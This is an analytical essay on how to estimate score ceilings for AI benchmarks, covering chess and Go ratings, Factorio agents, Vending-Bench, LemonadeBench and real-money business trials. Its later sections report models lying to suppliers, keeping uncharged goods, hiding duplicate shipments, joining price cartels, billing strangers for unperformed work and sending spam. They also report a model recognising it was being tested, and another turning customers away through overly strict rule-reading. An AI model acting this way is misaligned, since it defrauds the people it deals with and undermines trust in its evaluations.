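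Agreeing on a rating for perfect chess play is hard because nobody knows how often a strong player could draw against it. If a player rated 2800 drew one game in 50 against a perfect opponent and lost the rest, the player would score 1%, which puts the opponent at about 3600. If the player drew only one game in 500, the perfect rating would be about 4000.

Some rating lists already put Stockfish 15.1 above 4000. That doesn't disprove any of the estimates, because ratings from different groups of opponents are not comparable, as Stockfish's FAQ explains, and engines now play too few meaningful games against people to connect the scales.

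Others estimate how large a handicap a perfect player could give. Blass (2025) reports that Leela's team expects a future version to beat top humans at rook odds in classical games, whereas he believes most players think winning even at knight odds is impossible. He guesses that the limit is less than a knight. All three forecasts depend on how well people defend, because they are about exploiting people's mistakes.

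In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Before AlphaGo, professionals often guessed, from their own sense of how much they missed, that they would need between two and four stones against a perfect player. In 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, one of the world's best players, after giving him two stones. A perfect player should do at least as well as Fine Art, so the lower guesses now look doubtful, though one game is not enough to measure how far professionals are from perfect play.

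### Does chess show diminishing returns?

Chess has also been used to argue about returns to intelligence. In a January 2018 post for Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, the computer scientist Ed Felten observed that the Elo rating of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms had both grown exponentially. If designing better machines is like chess, he argued, there will be no intelligence explosion. A machine's intelligence, I, would grow at a rate proportional to log(I), so over time T it would grow roughly as T log(T), barely faster than a straight line. Felten did not claim to know that machine design is like chess, but he found it very plausible.

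His observation about Elo is correct, but the straight line depends on the unit. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so equal steps in rating multiply the odds by the same factor.

| Elo lead over a fixed opponent | Expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 100 to 1 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1,000 to 1 |

A program that gains 40 points a year would add about 41 percentage points to its expected score in the first decade, 8 in the second and less than one in the third. Its odds would improve tenfold in each decade. Its progress could therefore look almost finished when measured by expected score and exponential when measured by odds.

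In one match from Stockfish's data, an older version played a copy of itself that had one-eighth of the time. The version with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434. It scored 78% of the points, a lead of 218 Elo, and won 112 games for every loss. Its time advantage was three doublings, which added an average of about 73 Elo each. If further doublings kept adding that much, the ratio of its points to its opponent's would grow by about half each time.

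About a decade ago, the best engines could barely give knight odds to players rated 2100 in classical games. The Leela Chess Zero team now puts the break-even rating for knight odds near 2600. Engines were already winning nearly every level game against players of both strengths, so their win rate in level games would have shown little of this progress. The team estimates that knight odds are worth about 3 and rook odds about 4, counting the f-pawn as 1. Leela's classical break-even ratings for knight and rook odds are 200 points apart, so in that range an extra pawn of handicap lowers the break-even rating by about 200 points.

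Thinking time is also a useful unit, because it lets us compare better software directly with more computing. From balanced openings, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 108 Elo in games with about ten seconds a side and by 72 in games with about a minute, so its Elo advantage shrank in longer games. Its advantage in thinking time grew, because Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time to keep up in the short games and about 16 times as much in the longer ones. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the listed tests stop at eight times, where Stockfish 17 still had a small lead. By that estimate, three years of work on the software was worth roughly four doublings of computer speed in the longer games.

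Felten therefore needs a reason to prefer Elo as a measure of how fast machines could improve themselves. The expected score, which does flatten, matters to someone who wants to win a tournament, but the 16-fold gain matters more to someone who wants to save computing time. Because Stockfish does not design its own successor, chess can't show which of these cases machine design resembles.

There is evidence of diminishing returns from extra thinking time even in games that start from unbalanced openings, where draws matter less. A 20% difference in time was worth 38 Elo to Stockfish 7 but only about 25 to Stockfish 15.

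### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

For most of the last century, Go players had no stronger opponent to learn from. That changed after March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Strong programs became available to players over the following year. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines how professional play changed, using about 5.86 million moves from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021.

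The decision quality index scores a Go player's moves using KataGo, a superhuman Go program. For each position, KataGo picks its own best move and estimates the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one actually played. The index is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If the player would win 54% of the time after KataGo's move and 51% after their own, their move scores 97.

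The yearly trend was nearly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Shin and colleagues had expected more improvement in the earlier period. They controlled for each player's identity, so the yearly figures mostly show changes within players' careers. If each generation had been a little better than the last, some of that gain would have shown up as differences between players rather than between years. The flat trend is therefore weaker evidence about the profession as a whole than it looks.

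In each game, Shin and colleagues also identified the novel move, the first one that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game. All the other moves improved by about 0.6 points on average after AlphaGo. A player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so someone who gained 0.6 points on each, against an opponent who had not improved, would have a chance of winning about 18 percentage points higher by move 60.

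The novel moves improved more than the other moves. They were about 0.6 points worse before AlphaGo and only about 0.1 worse afterwards. Players also left known sequences earlier.

The players might have memorised the program's moves, as players of TIS-100 could have copied ideas from the models' programs. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways. They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the professionals' moves, and still found the rise in those that remained. They also found it in replies made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendations, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

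They found that decisions also improved between moves 21 and 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, so players could hardly have memorised the right answer for the whole board. The trend hardly changed when they added 600,000 moves from games the program played against itself and treated them as if they had been available before AlphaGo. If players had been copying new sequences from the program, many of their new moves should have stopped counting as new.

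These tests make it very unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences, but they do less to rule out memorised patterns. A Go player can learn a good way of playing in one corner and use it in a game whose overall position is unique. Such a move could count as the game's novel move, and it could be nearly as good as KataGo's choice without matching it. Knowing when to use the pattern takes judgement, but less than discovering it does.

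KataGo may also slightly overrate the style of play that people learned from similar programs. But programs that play in this style beat the best professionals, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

The most plausible reading is that players learned ideas they could apply in unfamiliar positions, especially in the opening. The study covers only the first 60 moves, so it does not show that they became better at calculating long fights or playing endings. Whether the improvement came from judgement, memory or both, it shows that Go still had better moves that professionals were able to play when their progress looked flat. Many began to play them once a program had shown them what to look for.

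## Factorio: a production score with no built-in maximum

Factorio is a computer game about building factories. Players can always make more goods, whereas a chess player cannot do better than win every game. They start by digging up ore and smelting it into metal plates, then build machines that do this for them. Conveyor belts and small robot arms called inserters move the plates to assembling machines, which turn them into gears, circuits and, much later, rocket parts. The factory also makes science packs, which laboratories consume to unlock better machines.

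*Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) estimates that a steady supply of electronic circuits, an early product, takes more than ten machines working together, and that a single rocket component takes more than 60. One misplaced machine can stop the whole factory.

The environment lets a language model play by writing short Python programs. The game runs each program, and the model reads the printed results and any error messages before writing the next one. The model has 10 commands for getting information, such as where the nearest iron ore is, and 13 for acting, such as placing a drill. The harness shows the model its last 32 programs and their results, and condenses everything earlier into a 1,024-token summary.

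In lab play, the model gets all the machines and technologies it needs and has to make one product at a set rate (16 a minute for solid goods). The easiest of the 24 tasks takes at most two machines, and the hardest takes nearly 100. In open play, the model starts in a new random world with the instruction to build the largest factory it can. It has 5,000 steps, each a single submission to the game.

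Lab play caps the score, so a factory that makes 40 plastic bars a minute gets the same credit as one that makes 16. Only open play uses the unbounded production score.

### What a plastic bar is worth

The production score is the value of everything the factory has made minus the value of everything it has used up. Raw materials have fixed prices, such as 3.1 points for iron ore and 3.0 for coal. The value of other goods depends on C, the total value of their ingredients:

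value = C × 1.025^(n − 2) + ln(e + 1) × √C

Here n is the number of different ingredients and e is the energy the recipe requires. If several recipes make the same product, its value is the lowest that any of them gives.

Hopkins and colleagues illustrate this with a factory that Claude 3.5 Sonnet built in the lab. It turns crude oil into gas and combines the gas with coal to make 40 plastic bars a minute, worth 352 points. The raw materials alone would be worth 224 points, so processing them adds 128 points, or 57%. The oil and coal don't count separately towards the score because the factory uses them up. Each additional identical factory would add another 352 points a minute.

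More elaborate processing adds proportionally less value as goods become more valuable, because the last term in the formula grows only with the square root of C. For a recipe with two ingredients and an e of 10, the product is worth 24% more than its ingredients if they are worth 100 points, but only 2.4% more if they are worth 10,000. Extra ingredients make little difference, since going from two to six raises the first term by about 10%. Each stage of a long production chain still adds value, but an advanced factory raises its score mainly by processing more material.

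### The first results

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of six models in the lab, completing 7 of the 24 tasks. Each model had four attempts per task, and 21.9% of Claude's attempts succeeded, compared with 16.6% for GPT-4o and 6.3% for Llama 3.3. Hopkins and colleagues had checked that all the tasks were possible, so the environment had not run out of solvable tasks.

In open play, Claude's median score over eight runs was 293,206, more than five times Llama's 54,998. But the two models reached nearly the same number of milestones, 28 for Claude and 26 for Llama. An agent reaches a milestone when it first makes a new kind of item or researches a new technology. Although Claude tried only slightly more things than Llama, it produced far more of the items it could make.

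Claude's score equals the value of about 95,000 iron ore. Hopkins and colleagues estimate that a rocket launch requires roughly ten million units of raw materials, so Claude's factory had produced roughly 1% of that amount. The comparison is rough because some of those units may be oil or other materials with different prices.

They also plotted each model's score against the number of steps on logarithmic axes, and found that stronger and weaker models had different slopes. On such a graph, a score that grows as a × tᵏ after t steps gives a straight line with slope k. The slope at any point equals the agent's current earnings per step divided by its average earnings per step so far. A slope of 1 therefore means the factory is earning at its average rate so far, and a higher slope means it is growing.

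Around step 3,000, Claude unlocked electric mining drills, and its score rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. Hopkins and colleagues present this as the payoff from investing in research. If the rise took the remaining 2,000 steps, however, Claude earned around 50 points per step, down from an average of 67 before it, and the log-log slope was ln(1.5) / ln(5/3), or about 0.8. Claude might have earned even less without the drills, so they may well have helped, but on these figures growth did not speed up. Steps are also an imperfect unit of time, because an agent's program can include waiting, and an agent that waits longer collects more goods per step.

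The production score normally keeps rising while the agent does nothing, as long as its machines are running. Several runs showed a flat score, which means the factory had almost stopped, perhaps because it had run out of fuel or filled its storage chests. A rising score does not show that the agent is still improving its factory, because an agent that has run out of ideas can still increase its total by leaving a few drills running.

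Many of the failures were spatial. Agents put machines too close together, left no room for belts or placed inserters wrongly. When a factory ran too slowly, they often checked whether each machine was working but not whether the machines were connected in the right order. They also repeated fixes that had already failed. In one run GPT-4o misused the same command for 78 steps in a row, getting the same error each time, and GPT-4o Mini twice stopped attempting the task and repeatedly requested a reset.

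Agents had particular trouble building on their own work. In the harder lab tasks, they made quick progress and then stalled or went backwards because they broke working parts of the factory while trying to extend or repair it. In open play, Gemini 2 Flash spent 100 steps making more than 300 wooden chests by hand. The harness may have contributed to these problems. Late in a run of 5,000 steps, a model could read less than 1% of its earlier programs in full, which must make it harder to tell why it had placed a belt where it did.

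### Undoing mistakes, and newer models

*Multi-Agent Factorio*, the May 2025 release notes for the Factorio Learning Environment, describes a direct test of the harness. A program that failed halfway could leave half-built machinery behind, and the agent then spent many steps trying to clear it up. The team let Claude 3.5 Sonnet return to the state before the failure and try again.

| Agent | Successful attempts in lab play |
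|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, able to undo failed programs | 28.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.4% |

Letting the older Claude undo mistakes improved performance almost as much as switching to the newer one. With undo, the older Claude also completed tasks it had never managed before, including making electronic circuits. This is strong evidence that poor recovery from errors had been limiting it, although being able to undo mistakes also makes the game easier. Human players can reload a saved game, but in ordinary play they have to fix their mistakes themselves.

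The version of the paper that Hopkins and colleagues presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference has 33 lab tasks across three settings, up from 24. The main finding is still that models lack strong spatial reasoning.

For release 0.3.0, the Factorio Learning Environment team tested the strongest models of September 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. For the first time, models completed some of the harder half of the tasks. Many did so by carrying goods by hand or stockpiling them in chests, without connecting the whole production line. To discourage this, the test makes the agent leave its factory alone for 60 seconds and then counts the output. But a well-stocked chest can still supply a machine for that long at 16 items a minute. The team notes that higher targets would make carrying by hand impractical.

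These results are not comparable with the earlier percentages, because the team gave each model eight attempts at a task and counted a single success as a pass. A model with a 22% chance of success on each attempt would pass 86% of the time.

Layout was still a problem in the spring of 2026. In *Claude Plays Factorio* (2026), a report on another harness, a blogger describes spending about an hour getting Claude to place two coal drills facing each other so that they would fuel one another. Claude was convinced that the drills needed a gap of two tiles. The blogger suspects that Claude had fuelled the first drill too early, so a lump of coal fell where the second drill should go. People soon learn to avoid this, but the blogger had to explain it to Claude several times.

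### The GPT-5.6 Sol rocket

*GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio* (Madden, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol launched a rocket in October 2026, after 13.5 hours of game time. The model ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, on a low thinking setting, and played by writing Python that used a small library Madden had made. The library limited the model to a human player's reach and vision, whereas the library the Gemini team used in Minecraft revealed blocks behind solid rock.

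Madden had planned to stop after blue science, a middle stage of the research tree where he expected the factory to become too hard to expand. Sol did well enough that he let it continue. Sol later failed to connect some of its late production systems, so it repeatedly carried supplies between parts of the factory, which slowed its progress considerably.

Carrying items by hand works for a rocket, which needs a fixed number of parts that enough trips will eventually deliver, but it works badly for a growing factory. If a round trip takes four minutes and the character can carry 2,000 items, hand delivery supplies at most 500 items a minute, no matter how many machines are at either end. A belt carries goods without taking any of the player's time, and the player can build a second one to carry more.

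The slowdown was therefore an agent limit, since the materials were available and Sol had already made the goods that needed moving. The low thinking setting Madden chose may have been part of that limit. Running the same model in the same world on a higher setting would help show how much the setting contributed.

In Madden's earlier attempts with GPT-5.5, the model failed to use belts at all. Sol used them for much of the game and then failed at larger connections, so it plateaued much later in the same kind of work. Madden gives no scores for the GPT-5.5 attempts, and it is unclear how much his improvements to the harness helped.

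Sol also played without biters, the native creatures that attack factories. Pollution attracts them, so a player who expands faster normally needs more defences. The Factorio Learning Environment also turns biters off, according to noddybear's October 2025 post *Show HN* on the forum Hacker News. Madden's result comes from a single run with his own harness, so it gives no success rate.

It also settles a doubt that Hopkins and colleagues had raised. They had shown that each step towards a rocket was possible from the one before, but did not know whether even a person could finish the chain in a reasonable time by writing programs. When the project launched in March 2025, Jack Hopkins (noddybear) predicted that nobody would "solve" Factorio within six months, or possibly for years. The rocket came 19 months later. Agents are nowhere near solving the game if that means building the largest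 possible factory.

A better test of Sol's factory would be to leave it alone for an hour and count the rocket parts it makes. *Factoriax* (2026), a simplified simulator for training agents, includes a small version of this test. Its easy rocket task requires 100 hulls and 100 engine units within 2,000 ticks (the simulator's units of time), which is too little time to assemble everything by hand. The time limit prevents Sol's shortcut, but the task brings back a hard cap because the run ends when the rocket is finished.

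### What people have built

Hopkins and colleagues outperformed their agents in the same amount of game time, but they did not run a formal study of human players. The game's achievements for launching a rocket within 15 hours and within 8 hours provide a rough standard, and Sol's time of 13.5 hours would fall between them. Speedrunners have launched rockets in under three hours, so a player who has practised one route many times could avoid most of the time Sol took.

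Many players continue after launching the rocket and build factories called megabases. A common standard is 1,000 of each kind of science pack per minute, more than 60 times the rate the lab tasks require, and some factories are much larger. Nobody could run a megabase by carrying goods between its parts. These factories are the clearest evidence that the game allows more production than Sol achieved, because they show what a player can build after solving the connection problems that Sol worked around.

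Players have also extended the game. *Thoughts on beating Pyanadons* (2026) is one player's account of finishing a modification with far longer production chains, which took 1,953 hours and 50 minutes, about 145 times as long as Sol's run. The difference reflects the modification's length as well as the player's skill, so it cannot serve as a human benchmark for the ordinary game. But it shows that someone can keep making progress for nearly 2,000 hours when there are enough new things to build. Pyanadons still has an end, as Minecraft's list does with the dragon.

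### Does the score ever stop rising?

The October 2025 post on Hacker News describes Factorio as having "effectively no performance ceiling". The formula supports this in one sense, since it sets no limit on the number of plastic bars it counts. But in any actual run, the environment still limits the score to a finite maximum.

The map is finite, with 4 × 10¹² tiles, or two million on each side, but computing power usually limits a factory long before space does. The game normally calculates 60 updates a second, and the whole world slows down when a factory is so large that each update takes more than a sixtieth of a second. Builders of megabases therefore choose designs that need less computation. A faster computer, or an experimenter willing to wait longer, would raise the limit without any change in the rules.

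The original Factorio Learning Environment also left out trains, logistics robots and programmable circuits, which players use in large factories. Hopkins and colleagues considered this acceptable because the agents of the time could not yet have used them. The omission would matter for a much better agent, which might plateau because it lacked these tools even though the full game left plenty of room to improve.

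Well below these limits, small differences in skill can lead to large differences in output in Factorio, because players can use what they produce to build more machines. If one agent doubles its output every hour and another every two hours, then after ten hours the first agent's output has grown 1,024-fold and the second's 32-fold. Growth can't continue at that pace forever, because nearby ore runs out and new sites are farther away.

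Research is different. Repeatable technologies continue after the rocket, each level adding a bonus, for instance to the yield from mining. Hopkins and colleagues use the number of items and technologies reached as their second measure of progress, and say it can distinguish agents at every level of skill because the list of technologies never ends. They also give an approximate rule for the resources that research tier N requires:

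cost = 1,000 × 2^(N − 1)

The next table shows how long a single tier would take two factories that spend all their output on research.

| Tier | Cost in resources | At 1,000 a minute | At 10,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 minute | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,000 | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 10 | 512,000 | 8.5 hours | 51 minutes |
| 20 | 524 million | 364 days | 36 days |

Given equal time, the larger factory gets only about three levels further. The game's designers chose this logarithmic curve, the same one as in the example of the agents that scored 78, 79 and 80. Not every repeatable technology follows this rule. The research needed for mining productivity rises by a fixed amount with each level, so progress slows more gently.

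Because the production score has no maximum, an agent can keep raising it as it improves, but each improvement may still count for less than the last. If an agent increased its output from 1,000 to 10,000 goods a minute, its production score would rise ten times as fast, but someone counting research tiers would see only three more and might conclude that the agent had nearly stopped improving.

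## Vending-Bench and real businesses: estimating what a good player could earn

Like Factorio, the simulated business Vending-Bench 2 has a score with no built-in maximum. Andon Labs, which designed it, estimates that a good player could finish with about $63,000. By November 2026 the best AI model had reached $16,484. If the estimate is right, that is about a quarter of what a good player could make, but nobody has measured a person playing near that level.

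### A year with one vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers online, orders by email, moves the goods from storage to the machine and sets the prices. It pays a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if the agent misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the deal after agreeing to it, and even honest ones haggle. Deliveries come late, suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end, so unsold stock is worth nothing.

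The customers come from the benchmark's first version, described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). For each product, a language model supplies a reference price, the usual daily sales at that price, and a measure of how strongly sales respond to price changes. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, season, weather and variety on offer, and adds noise.

Suppose a drink sells 10 cans a day at a reference price of $3, and each 1% added to the price loses 2% of the sales. The daily profit is then:

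| Cost per can | Sold at $2.70 | Sold at $3.00 | Sold at $3.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $14.40 | $15.00 | $14.40 |
| $0.75 | $23.40 | $22.50 | $20.40 |

With cans at $1.50, getting the retail price wrong by 10% reduces profit by only 4%. Halving what the agent pays its supplier raises profit by 50%, even if the retail price stays the same. This fits Andon Labs' observation that the top models work steadily through the whole year and are good at getting low prices, either by haggling or by finding a better supplier.

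### Where the $63,000 comes from

Andon Labs assumes that a good player stocks the most profitable products that models found in its early tests, and negotiates the suppliers down to half price. It allows 60 days to work this out, during which the player earns almost nothing. After that the player earns about $206 a day for 302 days, for a total of $62,212, or $62,712 with the starting $500.

The next table varies these assumptions. The effect of the half-price deal depends on the share of revenue spent on stock, so the table includes two values for that share at half price, 25% and 40%.

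| Assumption | Final balance |
|---|---|
| As Andon Labs has it | $62,700 |
| No learning period | $75,100 |
| 120 days of learning | $50,400 |
| 180 days of learning | $38,000 |
| A quarter less profit per day | $47,200 |
| Full-price stock (25% of takings at half price) | $42,000 |
| Full-price stock (40% of takings at half price) | $21,200 |
| Full-price stock (40%) and 120 days of learning | $17,100 |

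A good player who learned so slowly that half the year was wasted would still finish with more than twice the record. The supply price affects the estimate much more. If suppliers never came down to half price and the products had thin margins, a good but slow player would earn about as much as the best model does now, which would leave almost no room for improvement.

The $206 a day is also demanding, because nearly every slot would have to do as well as a best seller. The machine in the first version has 12 slots, so each would have to earn about $17 a day. In the best run that Backlund and Petersson report, the top-earning product was Red Bull, which the agent bought for $1.95 a can and sold at six or seven cans a day. If all 12 slots sold seven units a day, each unit would have to make about $2.45 in profit. An energy drink bought for $1 and sold for $3.50 would make that much, but a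 can of cola probably wouldn't.

But the environment's ceiling is higher than $63,000. A player who got the same products for free would make between $83,000 and $104,000 in those 302 days, depending on the margins. A player who found more valuable goods that customers would still buy from a machine could make more. How much more depends on the demand figures that a language model generates for each product, and nobody has worked out the maximum.

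The $63,000 is a calculation about a player who may not exist, whereas an Atari record is a score that somebody got. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the figure as what a strong human strategy could reach, and goes too far in concluding that top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. A few skilled people playing the full year would provide a much better baseline.

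### From $5,478 to $16,484

The record has tripled in a year. The November 2026 figure comes from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the leaderboard.

| Date | Best model | Final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 8.7% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 17.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 24.6% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26.2% |

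Andon Labs fits a straight line through the successive records up to September, and it rises $822 a month. If that continued, models would reach $63,000 in the summer of 2031. The line fits well, but it would look much the same whether the real limit were $20,000 or $200,000.

Some of the gaps between models are smaller than the noise. Each score is an average of five or six runs, and Andon Labs gives a spread of ±$1,074 for GPT-6 Astra and ±$2,094 for Claude Opus 5. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Astra by $970, which could be luck. Opus 5 scored only $245 more than the older Opus 4.7, too little to show which is better.

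Newer models have also earned less than older ones. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Opus 5 or Opus 4.7. Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422, and Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. Anthropic's models have shown no real gain since Opus 4.7, but the limit was in the agents, because GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon all earned over $14,000 in the same simulation. Someone who followed only Anthropic's models might have guessed at a ceiling of around $11,000.

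We know something about the cause of Fable 5.2's result. According to 新智元, it recognised the test and remembered reading the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a set-up, and it correctly doubted that the businesses it dealt with were real. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, haggled weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. It also had trouble with memory, and Andon Labs thinks its reluctance to take risks explains only part of the result. The 40% is also useful evidence about the estimate, because it means that better prices were available, though not that they go down to half.

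The balance doesn't include the cost of running the agent. A year of play costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which scored $14,428. Subtracting these fees would reduce Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

### Saturated or wide open?

The first Vending-Bench had a human score from one person, who played for five hours without knowing the task beforehand and finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and o3-mini $907 (the score then was net worth, including unsold stock). On this basis, Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) called the benchmark "already saturated" in *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)*, though they noted that it had only one human participant.

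The person was still selling after 67 simulated days, when the five-hour limit ended the run, and had made about $5 of profit a day. Sonnet's runs lasted roughly 124 days on average and earned about $14 a day, so it made money faster than the person did. By the same rough calculation, o3-mini earned less than $4 a day and probably finished ahead of the person only because it played for longer.

Sonnet was also very erratic. In its best run, it tracked daily sales and worked out that weekends were busier. In its shortest, it tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived, decided to close the business, and then tried to contact the FBI about the $2 daily fee that was still leaving its account. Every model eventually stopped selling in at least some of its runs. Since even the best agent fails in these ways, agents still have plenty of room to improve on this benchmark, regardless of how they compare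 with humans.

The choice of yardstick would matter just as much for Vending-Bench 2. If the same beginner had kept up $5 a day for a year, they would have finished with about $2,400. Gemini 4 Carbon has nearly seven times that, and 26% of Andon Labs' estimate. One figure makes the benchmark look finished and the other makes it look barely started, and both describe the same $16,484. (The second version has nastier suppliers, and a person would get better over a year, so the $2,400 is only an illustration.)

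Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues used a tougher standard for their own game, in which the player builds an amusement park on a 20-by-20 grid and tries to maximise its value. The experts they recruited beat the best agents by a factor of 11.4 on easy mode and 15.3 on medium. Part of that gap may come from the harness, because the basic agent could see only its last five moves and their results. But if they had also compared agents with experts on Vending-Bench, they might not have called it saturated.

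### A lemonade stand with a known maximum

A final balance also doesn't show what went wrong. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark about running vending machines at several sites, makes this point and lists newer simulations designed to trace gains and losses to particular decisions. *LemonadeBench* (Vyas, 2025) can do this precisely because its game is simple enough to solve on paper.

The agent runs a lemonade stand for 30 days, starting with $1,000. At a price of p dollars, a normal hour brings 50 − 10p customers. Each cup costs $0.37 to make, so the hourly profit before the $5 cost of opening is

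(50 − 10p)(p − 0.37).

This is highest where 53.7 − 20p = 0, at a price of about $2.69, which gives $53.59. Even the quietest hour, with 30% of normal trade, makes $11 after the opening cost, so the stand should open for all 15 possible hours. Together, those hours bring as much trade as 13.1 normal ones. The best day earns 53.59 × 13.1 − 75, or $627, and 30 such days earn $18,811.

OpenAI's o3 made $13,301, or 70.7% of the $18,811 ceiling. The weakest model Vyas tested, GPT-4.1 nano, made 6.3%. All five were OpenAI models from 2025, and newer models may well do better. That ceiling is slightly too low because it ignores the savings from buying ingredients on cheap days. It is also slightly unfair because it assumes the player knows the demand formula from the start, but learning the formula is cheap, since a day spent testing a price of $2 costs about $61 in lost profit.

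By the formula, short opening hours explain more of the missing 30% than timid pricing, which Vyas blames. A stand that charged o3's average price of $2.24 and did everything else right would still earn 96% of the maximum. But o3 opened for only 285 of the 450 possible hours. Even if it skipped the quietest ones, staying closed cost about $4,000 at the best price, nearly three quarters of the gap. Vyas's breakdown puts the loss from short hours at only $1,057 because it keeps each day's stock fixed. A stand with no spare lemons gains little by opening longer, but a player who opened longer would also buy more lemons.

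So here, unlike with the $63,000 figure, we can say to within a few percent how much room for improvement was left, and which mistake accounts for most of it.

### Does lying to suppliers count?

Some of the money in Vending-Bench 2 comes from deception. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the $1.00, which was 26% less than Opus 5.5 had been paying. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

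This affects the ceiling as well as the scores. Banning a strategy can lower the ceiling or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Vending-Bench 2 therefore has at least two ceilings, one for honest players and one for players willing to lie. Andon Labs' estimate depends on buying stock at half price, and it is unclear whether an honest buyer could do that. If an honest buyer could get only 25% off, and stock at half price cost 30% of revenue, the $63,000 estimate would fall to about $49,000.

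Honesty doesn't currently seem to hold models back. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned $15,515, more than Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or Grok 4.7, so an honest player can earn at least about that much. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026), a news forum post, repeats TechCrunch's summary that Opus 5 had lied and colluded its way to the top in July. But collusion can't have contributed to the $11,182 Opus 5 earned in the solo game, which has no other agents to collude with. Opus 5 joined price cartels in the arena, a separate version in which several agents run machines at the same location.

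Andon Labs could measure how much the lies earn by running the same model with and without an instruction to be truthful. Comparing different models can't show this, because a model that lies may also be worse at planning.

### Fifteen real businesses, all at a loss

In December 2026 Andon Labs published a test with real money, whose set-up Faisal (2026) summarises in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a debit card, a browser and web hosting, and chose what to sell. The rules banned cold outreach (contacting strangers to sell to them) and human help, and required delivery within 24 hours and easy refunds. The product also had to be something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

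Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the result for each business, and all 15 lost money.

| Model | Sales | Average loss | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, and it spent only $65 per business on advertising. It read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away, including one who wanted a Santa actor, even though an actor was available in time. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three models, so the ranking mostly reflects who spent least.

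Fable 5.2's five businesses took in $698, mainly from energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, and spent about $1,711. They turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into sales, compared with around 4% for a typical site run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, and the businesses would have lost around $70 in total, assuming extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. This gives some support to Andon Labs' view that models are getting close to running a profitable business. But the 1.7% rate is based on only 11 sales, so the true rate could easily be 1% or 3%.

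None of this is strong evidence about the ceiling. People do build profitable companies from $1,000, so a skilled player with enough time could clearly make a profit. In 77 hours, though, perhaps even a skilled player could not earn very much. A new business pays for its website and first advertisements immediately, but many of its sales come later, from new or returning customers. Even the imaginary player who makes $63,000 in Vending-Bench 2 earns almost nothing in the first 60 days. That player would be showing a loss after 77 hours, when some of the first deliveries had not yet arrived.

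The rules may also have reduced sales, but agents did no better in a test with looser rules. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. They sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours straight. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers over $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, but if a few people had paid and the experimenters had counted the money, Qwen would have earned the most by committing fraud.

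The seven agents also used about $2,800 of computing, or $400 each, which is more than each had available to invest. Andon Labs hasn't published the computing cost for its 15 businesses. If the cost per business was similar, Fable's average loss was closer to $600 than $200, and even a normal conversion rate would have left it well short of a profit. A run of several months would be a fairer test of whether the businesses can pay for themselves, although computing costs would grow along with sales.

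## EdgeBench and OWE-Bench: fitted and estimated ceilings in day-long tasks

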